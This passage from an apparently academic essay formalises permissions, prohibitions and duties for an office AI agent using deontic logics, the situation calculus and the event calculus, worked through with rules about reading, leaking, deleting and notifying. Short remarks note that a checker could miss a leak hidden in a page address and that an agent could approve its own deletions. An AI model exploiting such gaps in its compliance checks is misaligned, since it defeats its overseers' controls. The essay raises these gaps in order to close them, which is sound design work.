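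Abandoning DC's axiom also means losing the inference from "no exports" to "no encrypted exports". DB and DC define Forb(t) as Obl(−t), so this is an inference from Obl(−export) to Obl(−export ⊔ −encrypted), which is Ross's inference with "not exporting" in place of "mailing". Both inferences are therefore valid in DC but not in DB. With DB, a company that forbids exports would also need separate rules forbidding encrypted exports, compressed exports and so on.

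### Free choice

If the company tells the agent that it may read or summarise the price list, the agent should be able to conclude that it may read the list and that it may summarise it. Philosophers call this free-choice permission, and Hans Kamp drew attention to it in 1973. Weak permission does not support the inference, because one acceptable way of "reading or summarising" is enough to make the permission true. Weak permission does support an inference that nobody wants, from "may read" to "may read or leak". In DC it goes as follows:

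1. Perm(read): the agent may read the list.
2. Suppose that Forb(read ⊔ leak). By definition this is Obl(−read ⊓ −leak).
3. DC splits this duty into Obl(−read) and Obl(−leak).
4. Obl(−read) is the same as Forb(read), which contradicts line 1. Hence Perm(read ⊔ leak).

An "or" in a permission does not simply make the statement less informative, because a permission to do one thing or another gives a person more than a permission to do one of them. Bentzen uses an example to test the opposing reply, that the conclusion is true but unhelpful because it gives less information than the premise. A boss informs a member of his staff that working during July is allowed. Only in August does she learn that the full permission was to work *or* go on holiday, and the boss defends himself by saying that naming a single option was more precise. The excuse fails because he concealed one of her rights.

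Adding free choice to DC would let the agent infer "may read or leak" from "may read", and then "may leak". Bentzen derives a similar result from a duty: if you must send a letter, you must send it or burn it, so you may send it or burn it, and so you may burn it. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* (2025) calls this kind of result "permission explosion" and treats a guarded version of free choice as an alternative. An agent built on a language model has to interpret such permissions in ordinary English, so *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tests models on eleven basic patterns, including Ross's inference and free choice.

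Strong permission gives the right answer in both cases. Areces and colleagues include an axiom that makes SPerm(s ⊔ t) equivalent to SPerm(s) ∧ SPerm(t). Permission to read or summarise therefore includes permission for each, and permission to read does not imply permission to read or leak, because not all leaks are permitted.

Castro and Kulicki's *Deontic Logics based on Boolean Algebra* describes two ways to define duties in Segerberg's logic, with different consequences. If mailing is defined as obligatory when not mailing is forbidden, Ross's inference returns, because every event that is neither a mailing nor a burning is a non-mailing. The inference is harmless here, since a duty to mail or burn doesn't entail strong permission to do so. If mailing is instead defined as obligatory when not mailing lacks strong permission, the inference fails, but the duty becomes very weak, because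 it requires only that *some* way of not mailing lacks permission.

Strong permission extends too far because it covers every combination of actions that includes the permitted one. Dignum and colleagues point out that permission to fire a gun would include permission to fire it while aiming at the president. They propose an operator, "only", that limits the permission to firing the gun while doing nothing else. This is too strict for most purposes, because it would also rule out firing the gun while chewing gum. They therefore let the rule-writer specify a safe context, a set of other actions that do not change the relevant effects of the permitted one. The safe context for firing a gun would include chewing gum but not aiming at the president.

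For the office agent, keeping a log would be in the safe context of reading a document, but renting a server would not. Dignum and colleagues admit that finding the largest safe context is not simple. A rule-writer also can't assume that the relation holds in both directions. In their example, one may close the door, with or without opening the window, but must not open the window without closing the door. Opening the window is then in the safe context of closing the door, but not the other way round.

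### Bentzen's types and tokens

Bentzen keeps weak permission and changes the meaning of "or". He begins with a list of nine inferences that a deontic logic should allow, six that it should not, and two equivalences. He knows of no other logic that gets all of them right. He based the list on his sense of English and on discussions with others, and he did not test it statistically.

His models contain only the acceptable tokens available to one agent in one situation, and there must be at least one. The two deontic words then work like "some" and "all":

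- may[T]: at least one acceptable token is of type T.
- must[T]: every acceptable token is of type T.

"Not" and "and" have their usual meanings for sets. The type "T or S" contains all the acceptable tokens of T and all the acceptable tokens of S, provided each type has at least one. Otherwise, it is empty.

Suppose the agent has two acceptable tokens, reading the price list and summarising it, and no leak is acceptable. Then may[read or summarise] is true, and so are may[read] and may[summarise]. The agent must read or summarise, because every acceptable token is one or the other, but neither is compulsory by itself. Although may[read] is true, may[read or leak] is false, because "read or leak" is empty when no leak is acceptable. Ross's inference from must[mail] to must[mail or burn] fails for the same reason. If every acceptable token is a mailing and none is a burning, the first is true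 and the second is false.

The logic also keeps the inference from a ban on a type of action to bans on its subtypes. If no acceptable token is an export, then no acceptable token is an encrypted export. DC could not separate this inference from Ross's, but this logic can, because "not both exporting and encrypting" and "not exporting or not encrypting" are now different types.

| Inference | DB | DC | Segerberg's logic | Bentzen |
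|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must not export, so must not export encrypted | no | yes | yes | yes |
| May export, so may export medical records | no | no | yes | no |
| May read, so may read or leak | no | yes | no | no |
| May read or summarise, so may read | no | no | yes | yes |
| Must mail, so must mail or burn | no | yes | depends on the definition of duty | no |

A computer can always decide whether a formula of this logic is satisfiable. Tokens that belong to exactly the same types are interchangeable, so a model needs only one of them. A satisfiable formula that mentions n basic types therefore has a model with at most 2ⁿ tokens. For five types, the limit is 32 tokens, but a program that tried every non-empty set of them would have to check more than four billion cases.

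The new "or" causes a problem in prohibitions, which the benchmarks do not cover. "The agent must not delete or leak" is written must[not (delete or leak)]. If no leak is acceptable, then "delete or leak" is empty, so every acceptable token counts as not being of that type. The formula is then true even if some deletions are acceptable, so it does not entail that the agent must not delete. A rule-writer therefore has to state the two bans separately.

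Bentzen also leaves out quantifiers, sequences of actions and conflicting duties. His models contain no unacceptable tokens, so they cannot describe a breach, though he suggests adding them. The logic is therefore better suited to testing what follows from a short list of instructions than to checking a log of what an agent did.

### Weak and strong permission in one language

Castro and Maibaum designed their logic for programs that must cope with faults, where permitted actions represent normal behaviour. They start from a finite list of basic actions and treat an event as a combination of actions that happen together. A complete description of which basic actions take place fits exactly one event. For such a description, weak and strong permission coincide, because permitting some matching event is the same as permitting every matching event when there is only one.

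Take exporting, encrypting and including medical records as the basic actions. Four events involve an export: the export alone, the export with encryption, the export with medical records, and the export with both. Suppose the company permits all of them except the export of unencrypted medical records. Then:

- WPerm(export) is true and SPerm(export) is false.
- SPerm(export ⊓ −medical) is true.
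- WPerm(export ⊓ medical) is true and SPerm(export ⊓ medical) is false.
- SPerm(export ⊓ medical ⊓ encrypted) is true.

The weak permissions show that the agent can do this type of task acceptably, and the strong ones show what it has to add or avoid.

The method proves a formula by assuming its negation and looking for a contradiction. If it finds none, it usually produces a counterexample, which can show a rule-writer what the rule fails to cover. It needs at most polynomial memory in the length of the formula, whereas most comparable logics are harder to compute with.

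Each new tool adds actions that can be combined with the existing ones, and these new combinations can falsify a formula that was valid for the old list of actions. Castro and Maibaum prove that for any given formula one can calculate how many actions a program must consider to establish that the formula holds for every list. A company could therefore check which general conclusions will remain valid after the next software update, though it would still have to decide whether the new combinations are acceptable.

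### Ensuring and admitting an outcome

So far each action has been acceptable or unacceptable in itself, but companies also write permissions in terms of outcomes, which may depend on what others do. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a new factory on a river. An older factory upstream dumps up to 60 grams of a pollutant a day, and the fish die if the total exceeds 100 grams. The city permits the new factory to dump any amount as long as the fish are not killed.

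An action *ensures* an outcome if the outcome follows whatever the others do, and *admits* of it if the outcome remains possible. Dumping 20 grams ensures that the fish survive. Dumping 60 grams only admits of it, because the fish die if the other factory dumps more than 40. Combining this distinction with strong and weak permission gives four cases:

- Strong permission to ensure: every action that ensures the outcome is permitted. The factory may dump any amount up to 40 grams.
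- Strong permission to admit: every action that admits of the outcome is permitted. The factory may dump any amount up to 100 grams.
- Weak permission to ensure: some permitted action ensures the outcome. If a contract obliges the factory to dump at least 30 grams, it can still dump 35 and keep the fish safe.
- Weak permission to admit: some permitted action admits of the outcome. If the contract requires at least 50 grams, no permitted amount guarantees that the fish survive, but they may survive anyway.

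Shi proves that none of the four can be defined in terms of the others when there are several agents or when chance plays a part. With a single agent and no chance, ensuring and admitting are the same, but the office agent is seldom in that position. If the cloud provider's prices vary with demand, a server that will cost between 80 and 120 dollars a day admits compliance with R5 but does not ensure it. The permission "You may rent any server that keeps the bill within 100 dollars" does not specify whether the agent may rent this server.

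The formula for strong permission to ensure requires all the safe amounts to be permitted, but it would still be true if every other amount were permitted as well, so it does not by itself forbid the factory to dump more than 40 grams. On this reading, Shi still takes the regulation to mean that the factory should not exceed 40 grams. That limit must come from another rule, or from a convention about what the rules do not expressly permit.

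### Actions that no rule mentions

None of the five rules mentions printing, so in Segerberg's logic a printing can be neither permitted nor forbidden. Lawyers often fill such gaps with what Castro and Kulicki call the closure principle: what is not forbidden is allowed. Segerberg's logic does not contain this principle, and adding it for every basic type has absurd results. Their example concerns driving and smoking, but the argument also works for R1. Suppose that R1 gives strong permission to read public documents, and that the agent can rent a server while reading:

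1. SPerm(read), so SPerm(read ⊓ rent).
2. If renting were forbidden, read ⊓ rent would be both forbidden and permitted. Only an impossible type can be both, and read ⊓ rent is possible. So renting is not forbidden.
3. By the closure principle, SPerm(rent): the agent may rent any server at any price.

The argument moves from one acceptable combination to every token of a type. To avoid this step, the principle should apply only to individual tokens. Castro and Maibaum's complete descriptions can express this restriction, but Segerberg's language cannot, because its terms do not distinguish a set with one token from a set with many.

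A company can then choose between two conventions. Under default-allow, a token is acceptable unless it belongs to a forbidden type. Under default-deny, it is acceptable only if it belongs to a strongly permitted type. Standard deontic logic cannot express the difference because it defines "permitted" as "not forbidden", which makes "whatever is not permitted is forbidden" true by definition. Default-deny needs a notion of permission that is independent of prohibition.

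Under default-allow, R1 is redundant because the office agent could read public documents anyway. The agent may also print, post on social media or do anything else the rules don't mention. Under default-deny, the agent may read public documents and do very little else. R2 forbids unapproved deletions but does not permit approved ones, so the agent could not delete a record even with approval, unless the company counts the approval as an express permission. R3 presupposes that the agent may install software, but no rule permits it.

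Some permissions are implicit in others. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* describes "dynamic" permission, which covers an action if forbidding it would block the use of an explicit permission. If the agent must log in to a server to read the public documents, R1 would also cover the login. This makes default-deny less rigid, but the checker needs information about which actions are necessary for which others.

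Default-deny is safer when the rule book is incomplete, because a forgotten rule then leads to a refusal instead of an unexpected action. It is also easy to program, because the checker searches for a derivation of permission and refuses if it finds none. In DB, the checker would instead have to prove the absence of a duty.

### One tool call under two rules

Suppose the agent is preparing a quotation and makes a single tool call to open a public price list on a supplier's website. It has put a client's confidential account number into the page address as a search term, so the call also sends that number to the supplier. The same call therefore reads a public document, which R1 permits, and sends confidential data outside the company, which R4 forbids.

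With R1 as a strong permission, Segerberg's logic gives the following result:

1. SPerm(read), from R1.
2. Forb(send), from R4.
3. SPerm(read ⊓ send), because strong permission passes to subtypes.
4. Forb(read ⊓ send), because prohibition does too.
5. Hence read ⊓ send is impossible.

The agent has just made such a call, so the rules as written cannot both be true. Dignum and colleagues prove a similar result for permissions with safe contexts, where a permitted action cannot be combined with a forbidden one. Bentzen reports an example of the problem by Frank Veltman. Some ways of eating a pear involve killing a person at the same time, so if permission to eat a pear requires every way of doing so to be acceptable, nobody may eat a pear. By the same reasoning, if R4 stands, the possibility alone of the agent's tool call would cancel its permission to read any public document.

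If R1 is a weak permission, it is compatible with R4. R4 forbids the call, and R1 remains true as long as some other reading is acceptable. This works well under default-allow, where R4 blocks the call and ordinary readings go ahead. It fails under default-deny, because a weak permission doesn't authorise any particular reading.

A company that wants default-deny should therefore write R1 as SPerm(read ⊓ −send), a strong permission to read in ways that do not send confidential data outside. It would have to add a similar exception for every other prohibition, including any it introduces later. Policy engines, programs that check each request against a set of rules, can get the same effect by letting prohibitions override permissions. Either way, the checker has to detect that the page address contains confidential data. If it classifies calls only by tool name, it will treat this call as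 an ordinary read and allow it.

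## How can a rule depend on what has already happened?

Under R2, the agent may delete a customer record only if someone has approved the deletion. Lokhorst's system DE can derive the agent's permission from the manager's approval, but its formulas don't record the order of events. If the manager approves a deletion at noon and withdraws the approval at one o'clock, DE implies that the agent both is and isn't permitted to delete the record. The situation calculus avoids this contradiction by stating every changeable fact relative to a history of actions.

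### Histories as terms

The situation calculus has separate variables for objects, actions and situations. An action is a term such as delete(4471), so quantifiers can range over actions. If s is a situation, then do(a, s) is the situation that results from performing a in s. In nested terms, the innermost action happens first. For example, do(delete(4471), do(approve(4471), S0)) is the history in which a manager approves the deletion of record 4471 and the agent then deletes it.

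The term delete(4471) names a narrow event type. An event token corresponds to an action together with the situation in which somebody performs it.

Four foundational axioms describe the structure of histories. One of them makes two histories identical only if they contain the same actions in the same order:

do(a₁, s₁) = do(a₂, s₂) → (a₁ = a₂ ∧ s₁ = s₂)

This axiom separates a deletion that follows its approval from one that precedes it:

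1. Suppose that do(delete(4471), do(approve(4471), S0)) = do(approve(4471), do(delete(4471), S0)).
2. By the axiom, delete(4471) = approve(4471).
3. The theory also contains "unique names" axioms, by which different action names stand for different actions. Line 2 is therefore false, and the two histories are different.

Two more axioms define when one situation comes before another, written s ⊏ s′. Nothing comes before S0, and s comes before do(a, s′) if s comes before s′ or is s′. The fourth is an induction axiom, under which all situations have a property if S0 has it and every action preserves it. This axiom is second-order because it quantifies over properties, but many practical checks do not need it.

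### What the agent can do and what it may do

For each action, a precondition axiom uses the predicate Poss to state when someone can perform it. The agent can delete a record only if the record is in the database:

Poss(delete(r), s) ↔ InDatabase(r, s)

Approval is not a condition here because Poss describes which actions are possible, not which are permitted. If a rule-writer added it, the theory would treat every unapproved deletion as impossible. An auditor who found such a deletion in the log could still write the log as a history, but the theory would classify that history as one that could not have happened, not as a breach of R2.

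*Integrating State Constraints and Obligations in Situation Calculus* (Demolombe and Pozos Parra, 2009) illustrates the difference with a bus driver at a junction. A traffic jam physically stops the bus, because two vehicles cannot be in the same place, but a red light does not. A company can sometimes make a rule impossible to break. If the database rejects unapproved deletions, approval does belong in the precondition. The main example in *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) has a precondition of this kind, since an agent needs an employee's credential to press the button that opens a door.

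### The frame problem

The theory must also describe what each action changes and what it leaves unchanged, which is harder. For example, the approval for record 4471 is still in force after the agent reads a price list, but this does not follow from a list of the effects of reading. One could write a separate axiom for each fact that each action leaves unchanged, but with 40 actions and 100 fluents, this could take nearly 4,000 axioms. AI researchers call this difficulty the frame problem.

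In 1991 Reiter proposed writing one axiom for each fluent instead. This "successor state axiom" has the following form:

F(do(a, s)) ↔ (a makes F true in s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬(a makes F false in s))

F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was already true and the action did not end it. The "only if" assumes that the writer has listed every way F can change. If the company's approvals lapse when a manager leaves, but the writer omits this, the theory will prove that an expired approval is still valid.

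Successor state axioms shorten the theory but not necessarily the reasoning. If an agent has performed 10,000 actions since an approval, a program that reasons backwards may have to go through all of them to establish that the approval still stands. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, distinguishes the problem of representing what stays the same, which these axioms solve, from the problem of inferring it. He offers a different formalism, the fluent calculus, for inference.

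### Event types as formulas

A rule can describe a broad event type with a formula about an action and a situation. R4 forbids leaks, which one can define as follows:

Leak(a, s) ↔ ∃m ∃y (a = send(m, y) ∧ Outside(y) ∧ Conf(m, s))

An action a is a leak in s if it sends a message that is confidential in s to a recipient outside the company. The prohibition in R4 is then ∀a ∀s (Leak(a, s) → ¬Permitted(a, s)).

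Conf mentions the situation because a document's status can change:

Conf(m, do(a, s)) ↔ a = classify(m) ∨ (Conf(m, s) ∧ a ≠ publish(m))

If a new price list is confidential in S0, then send(prices, rossi) is a leak in S0, but not in do(publish(prices), S0), the situation after the list is published. The tool call is the same in both cases, so a checker that looked only at the call and its arguments could not determine which one was forbidden.

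Claßen and Delgrande's *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus* gives a general method for writing such formulas. It describes event types in GOLOG, a programming language for the situation calculus, and translates each description into a formula step by step. A leak would be "pick some m and y, test that y is outside the company and m is confidential, and send m to y". In the formula for Leak, "pick" becomes ∃, the test becomes a condition on s, and the sending becomes a = send(m, y).

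Claßen and Delgrande also combine types with "and", "or" and "not", and prove that the combinations obey the laws of Boolean algebra, as in Lokhorst's DB. "Not deleting" here means performing one action other than a deletion. This avoids a difficulty in Lokhorst's later systems, where a type and its complement could not both occur on the same day. An agent can delete a record and then read a document, because each formula applies to one action at one point in the history.

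They give every action an extra place for "aspects", meaning how someone performs it. For instance, send(m, y; {encrypted}) covers only encrypted sendings, while send(m, y; {}) covers all sendings. Without aspects, a rule-writer would have to foresee every detail that a later rule might mention and give each its own place in the action term.

### R2 in full

R2 needs a fluent Approved(r, s), which is true if an approval to delete record r is in force in s. The action approve(r) makes it true, and revoke(r) or delete(r) ends it:

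- Approved(r, do(a, s)) ↔ a = approve(r) ∨ (Approved(r, s) ∧ a ≠ revoke(r) ∧ a ≠ delete(r))
- Permitted(delete(r), s) ↔ Approved(r, s)
- ¬Approved(r, S0)

Deleting a record uses up the approval. If someone later restores the record from a backup, the agent needs a new approval to delete it again. Under the definition of Permitted, an approval also counts as an express permission, which the agent needs under default-deny.

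Suppose that a manager approves the deletion of record 4471, and the agent then reads a price list. May it now delete record 4472? A method called regression answers the question by removing one action at a time until only S0 is left. Let s₁ be do(approve(4471), S0) and s₂ be do(read(prices), s₁):

1. The query is Permitted(delete(4472), s₂).
2. By the definition of Permitted, this is equivalent to Approved(4472, s₂).
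3. By the axiom for Approved, this is equivalent to read(prices) = approve(4472) ∨ (Approved(4472, s₁) ∧ read(prices) ≠ revoke(4472) ∧ read(prices) ≠ delete(4472)).
4. Reading is not approving, revoking or deleting, so line 3 reduces to Approved(4472, s₁).
5. By the same axiom, this is equivalent to approve(4471) = approve(4472) ∨ (Approved(4472, S0) ∧ approve(4471) ≠ revoke(4472) ∧ approve(4471) ≠ delete(4472)).
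6. Approving one record is not approving another, so line 5 reduces to Approved(4472, S0).
7. No approvals are in force in S0, so the answer is no.

For record 4471, line 5 would contain approve(4471) = approve(4471), which is true, so the agent may delete that record.

By the regression theorem, a query follows from the whole theory exactly when the rewritten query follows from the facts about S0 and the unique names axioms. A program can therefore ignore the second-order induction axiom. Regression applies only to queries that name a particular history, which excludes "In every possible history, the agent deletes only approved records" because it quantifies over situations. A company can use regression to check a log or a proposed next step, but not to prove in advance that the agent will always comply.

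The axiom for Approved also has two gaps that are easy to overlook. It does not specify who gives the approval, so an agent with access to the approval tool can authorise its own deletions. Writing approve(m, r) and requiring m to be a manager prevents this. The axiom also allows a manager to approve the deletion of a record that is already gone. That approval would stay in force and cover another deletion if someone restored the record. Requiring the record to be in the database at the time of approval prevents this.

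### Remembering the past or looking it up

The fluent Approved stores the only fact about the past that R2 needs. In Reiter's axioms, what an action requires and what it changes depend only on the current situation, so any relevant fact about the past must be stored in fluents. Gabaldon's extension lets an axiom refer directly to earlier situations. *Specifying an Obligation Taxonomy in the Non-Markovian Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2025) uses this extension to define several types of obligation.

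In this style, R2 needs no special fluent. The agent may delete r in s if someone approved the deletion in an earlier situation and nobody has revoked the approval or deleted r since then. This is close to how people would state the rule. It also lets a company apply a new rule to events that predate it, if the log still exists. However, the checker must keep the log and search it. With the fluent, the checker only needs to store one yes-or-no value for each record and update that value after each action.

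Claßen and Delgrande take the opposite approach and turn rules about the order of actions into fluents. For a rule about what the agent should do immediately before helping a neighbour, they add a fluent that is true if the agent's last action was of the relevant type. An ordinary planning program can then apply the rule.

### Lawful histories

Once the rules determine which actions are permitted in each situation, one can define a lawful history recursively:

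- Lawful(S0)
- Lawful(do(a, s)) ↔ Lawful(s) ∧ (ByAgent(a) → Permitted(a, s))

The condition ByAgent(a) means that only the agent's own actions count, so a colleague's unapproved deletion does not make the agent's history unlawful. Kalala and colleagues similarly define an executable history as one in which each action was possible when it occurred and the actions are in chronological order. An executable history can be unlawful, as the log of a real breach is. A plan to delete a record that does not exist may be lawful, but it is not executable.

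Suppose the agent deletes record 4471 and the manager approves the deletion an hour later:

1. Approved(4471, S0) is false, so Permitted(delete(4471), S0) is false.
2. Hence do(delete(4471), S0) is not lawful.
3. Hence do(approve(4471), do(delete(4471), S0)) is not lawful either, because a history is lawful only if its earlier part is.

No later action can make this history lawful again. That is correct for an audit, but it doesn't help the agent decide what to do next, since all its options are now equally unlawful. Claßen and Delgrande therefore use a number instead of a yes-or-no answer. The number starts at 0 and increases with each bad action by an amount they calculate from rules of the form "if you do this, you ought to do that". A planner can then choose the continuation with the lowest total.

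### Actions that create duties

In R3, an action creates a duty that did not exist before, because the agent has to notify the security officer only after installing software. One can represent this duty with a fluent of its own:

MustNotify(p, do(a, s)) ↔ a = install(p) ∨ (MustNotify(p, s) ∧ a ≠ notify(p))

The duty begins when the agent installs program p and ends when it notifies the officer about p. This formula leaves out the 60-minute deadline. Demolombe and Herzig (2004), in *Obligation Change in Dependence Logic and Situation Calculus*, point out that duties also have a frame problem, since one needs to know which duties an action leaves unchanged. Following Reiter's idea, they solve it by assuming a complete list of the actions and circumstances that can change a duty. For simplicity, they allow only duties with a very basic logical form. Pozos-Parra and Demolombe (2005), in *The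 Chisholm paradox and the situation calculus*, also represent obligations as fluents, each with its own successor state axiom.

In their 2009 paper, Demolombe and Pozos Parra instead aim to design agents that obey the rules. Their robot moves along a track and must not be at a crossing when the light is red. They add an axiom to its beliefs: if it believes it is just in front of a red light, after its next action it will believe it is still in the same place. A planner that uses these beliefs will not find a plan that goes through a red light, because driving forward does not appear to move the robot.

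This method cannot represent deliberate disobedience. If the robot drove on anyway, the axioms would make it believe that it was both at the crossing and still in front of it. Demolombe and Pozos Parra rule this out by assuming that the conditions that start a belief never coincide with those that end it. The robot may still break the rule by mistake if it does not know its position or the colour of the light, so they suggest another axiom that makes the robot leave the crossing as soon as it discovers the mistake.

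### A general operator for obligation

MustNotify covers only one duty. A general operator would turn any description of a fact into a statement that the fact is obligatory. According to a 2026 workshop paper by Kalala and colleagues, earlier work by Demolombe, alone and with Herzig, ranked alternative situations by how ideal they were. A sentence was obligatory if it was true in all the most ideal alternatives.

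Kalala and colleagues remove the ranking. They use a relation O(s′, s), which means that s′ is an acceptable alternative to s, and define obligation as follows:

Oblg(φ, s) means ∀s′ (O(s′, s) → φ is true in s′)

This is the possible-worlds account of standard deontic logic, with situations as the worlds. Ross's inference is valid again, because if φ is true in every acceptable alternative, so is "φ or ψ". Unlike in the standard account, O is a fluent, so actions can change which alternatives are acceptable.

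In their example, unlocking a door creates a duty to have it locked again, and locking it creates a duty to have the manager notified. They divide actions into three kinds:

- Ordinary actions, such as walking to the door, leave the duties as they were. The acceptable alternatives after the action are the old ones with the same action added.
- Obligation-producing actions, such as unlocking the door, make a fact obligatory. Only alternatives in which the fact is true remain acceptable.
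- Obligation-releasing actions, such as notifying the manager, end a duty by making the required fact true.

Their main theorem is that an obligation-producing action creates its duty, which persists as long as the required fact is false and ends when the fact becomes true. They also extend regression to duties. For an ordinary action, "φ is obligatory after the action" becomes "it is obligatory before the action that φ be true after it". Repeating such steps turns a question about present duties into one about the duties in S0.

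The paper fully proves only the part about ending duties, and this proof shows that the axiom is too strong. After a releasing action, the axiom keeps only alternatives in which the required fact is false, so by the definition of Oblg, it becomes obligatory for the fact to be false. So once the agent has notified the manager, it ought to be the case that the manager has *not* been notified. To end the duty, the fact only needs to be false in one acceptable alternative, and it can be true in the others.

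Even with a corrected axiom, ending a duty as soon as the required fact is true works better for R3 than for R5. A duty to keep the daily bill at or below 100 dollars would end the first time the bill was within that limit, even if the servers kept running and pushed it over later that day.

### Duties about facts and duties about actions

Demolombe and Pozos Parra, like Kalala and colleagues, attach duties to facts, such as the robot not being at the crossing or the door being locked. These duties, called oughts-to-be, work well when the result matters more than how it is achieved. If it is obligatory that the security officer has been notified, the agent can choose when and how to do so. The rule-writer does not have to list 60 possible minutes, as Lokhorst's workaround requires, but a deadline would still need a separate condition.

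A duty that a fact be true does not specify who must make it true. Kalala and colleagues explain that the agent itself must get the door locked, but the formula Oblg(locked(D), s) does not include the agent. If someone else locks the door, the duty ends. That may be acceptable for doors, but R3 requires the notice to come from the agent.

Prohibitions are harder to express in terms of facts. "Record 4471 is not in the database" is true after an approved deletion as well as an unapproved one, so making this fact forbidden would not capture R2. A rule-writer could add a fluent that records the breach:

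WronglyDeleted(r, do(a, s)) ↔ (a = delete(r) ∧ ¬Approved(r, s)) ∨ WronglyDeleted(r, s)

A rule could then oblige the agent to ensure that no record has been wrongly deleted. A fact-based language can therefore express R2, but only by using an extra fluent to convert a rule about an action into a rule about a fact. The formula "a = delete(r) ∧ ¬Approved(r, s)" already describes an event type, so it is simpler to forbid the event type directly, as Claßen and Delgrande do. They treat all their rules as oughts-to-do.

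### One timeline or many histories

The event calculus, which Govindarajulu and Bringsjord extended with operators for knowledge and obligation, is the main alternative to the situation calculus. Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot introduced it in 1986. It places dated events on a single timeline, and a fluent holds at a given time if an earlier event initiated it and no event in between terminated it. R2 then looks like this:

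- Initiates(approve(r), approved(r), t)
- Terminates(revoke(r), approved(r), t)
- Terminates(delete(r), approved(r), t)
- Breach(r, t) ↔ Happens(delete(r), t) ∧ ¬HoldsAt(approved(r), t)

Suppose the log shows that the agent deleted record 4471 at 14:05 and a manager approved the deletion at 15:05. No event before 14:05 initiated the approval, so the deletion was a breach. This conclusion depends on the log being complete, because the event calculus deals with the frame problem by assuming that no events happened except those on record. If an approval from 13:50 were missing from the log, the checker would wrongly report a breach.

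The event calculus is convenient for auditing because it has a single timeline. Logs usually have timestamps, so a program can check the deadline in R3 just by subtracting one time from another. The situation calculus can also include times, as Kalala and colleagues do with terms such as unlock(D, 10), but this requires extra axioms for when actions occur and when situations begin.

The situation calculus is more convenient for comparing actions that the agent has not yet taken. The histories do(delete(4471), s) and do(read(prices), s) exist in the theory even if the agent never performs either action. A checker can therefore evaluate a proposed tool call, and several possible continuations, before anything happens. In the event calculus, it would have to add each hypothetical event to a copy of the timeline. Kalala and colleagues prefer the situation calculus because programmers can use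 GOLOG to build complex actions out of simple ones.

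## Can a rule over events forbid leaving something undone?

Suppose the agent installs an editor and never notifies the security officer. Its history lists only what it did, so the predicate Permitted cannot apply to the missing notice. A rule against omissions therefore has to describe a stretch of history instead of a single action, and whoever writes it has to decide what "not notifying" means.

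### Three readings of "not notifying"

"The agent did not notify the officer" can mean at least three things:

- No notice occurred between two points in the history.
- The agent did something else: it performed an action, and that action was not a notice.
- The agent refrained: it was able to send the notice and did not.

If the agent is idle for an hour, it sends no notice, but it doesn't do something else either. If the mail server is down for the whole hour, the agent sends no notice and may do plenty of other things, but it doesn't refrain from sending one.

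The first reading needs only the order of situations. Write s ⊑ s′ if s comes before s′ or is the same situation. Then:

NoNotice(p, s, s′) ↔ s ⊑ s′ ∧ ¬∃s″ (s ⊑ s″ ∧ do(notify(p), s″) ⊑ s′)

In words, s′ is not earlier than s, and nobody sent a notice about program p between s and s′. A checker can establish this by reading the log between the two points, so the list of events doesn't need to include omissions.

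NoNotice does not by itself describe a fault, because it also holds for every program that nobody has installed. To turn it into a rule, the company has to specify which event starts the interval and what ends it.

### Not doing two things in a row

The second reading treats "not notifying" as an action, which a rule can then forbid like any other. Meyer, in *Deontic Dynamic Logic*, looks back on a system of this kind that he published in 1988. In it, [a]φ means that φ holds after action a, and V means that there is a violation. With −a for "not a", the deontic notions are:

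- F a means [a]V: an action is forbidden if doing it leads to a violation.
- O a means F(−a): an action is obligatory if not doing it is forbidden.

The difficulty starts with sequences. Suppose the company requires the agent to back up the database and then notify the officer, written backup ; notify. Meyer's rule is that not doing a sequence means either not doing the first part, or doing the first part and then not the second. With + for a choice between actions:

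−(a ; b) = −a + (a ; −b)

He chose this rule because of what it implies about duties:

1. O(backup ; notify) means [−(backup ; notify)]V.
2. By the rule, this is [−backup + (backup ; −notify)]V.
3. A choice is certain to lead to a violation only if both options do, so [−backup]V and [backup][−notify]V.
4. Hence O backup ∧ [backup]O notify: the agent must make the backup and, once it has, must notify.

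Meyer notes that step 3 holds in his system only under certain conditions. His rule for negation also requires a complicated semantics, in which each action stands for a set of infinite sequences of steps. Later work has therefore often allowed "not" only in front of single actions.

Claßen and Delgrande discuss two alternatives. The first, proposed by Heinrich Wansing in 2004, equates refraining from a sequence with refraining from all its parts, so that −(a ; b) = −a ; −b. They report Jan Broersen's objection that this may be too strong in many contexts. The second is logical negation, by which −a leads from s to s′ whenever a does not. They reject it because it would let an agent travel back in time. Eating a pizza never leads to the initial situation S0, so *not* eating a pizza could take the agent back there.

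One can repair plain negation by considering only situations that the agent can still reach from s. This prevents time travel but causes another problem. Reading a document after the backup and the notice leads to a different situation from the one that the two actions produce by themselves. The longer history therefore counts as a way of not doing "backup ; notify". The three definitions classify the agent's conduct as follows:

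| What the agent does | Meyer: not done? | Wansing: not done? | Repaired plain negation: not done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back up, notify | no | no | no |
| Back up, read | yes | no | yes |
| Read, notify | yes | no | yes |
| Read, read | yes | yes | yes |
| Back up, notify, read | no | no | yes |

If a duty is a ban on not doing something, these differences determine which agents have broken it. With Wansing's definition, an agent that makes the backup and then reads a price list has not broken the duty, because it refrained from only one of the two parts. With repaired plain negation, an agent that does both parts correctly breaks the duty as soon as it takes a third step. Meyer's definition gives the results a company would expect.

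Claßen and Delgrande avoid the choice by negating only single actions, which is all they need to rank actions from better to worse. A rule-writer can still use their definition to write out Meyer's reading, which for histories of two steps is "something other than a backup, then anything, or anything, then something other than a notice". *To Do Something Else*, by Ju and van Eijck, presents two deontic logics that formalise refraining differently, so even logicians who reason about actions in this way have not settled the question.

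Meyer's negation also distinguishes actions by name rather than by effect, which he admits may be controversial. Doing a different action counts as not doing a, even if the two have the same effect. If the installer has a separate "alert" tool that sends the officer the same message, using it would count as not notifying. A company that accepts either tool should define the event type broadly enough to cover both.

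None of these definitions is enough for R3. If "not notifying" means performing one action other than a notice, then an agent forbidden to do it must notify before it does anything else. Méry and Merz, in *Event Systems and Access Control*, consider a similar reading, on which an obligation to do one thing prohibits everything else, and reject it as too strict. For example, it would prohibit a user who has to change a password from logging in first. Forbidding "not notifying" is also too lax, because an agent that does nothing never performs the forbidden action.

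### A deadline needs a clock

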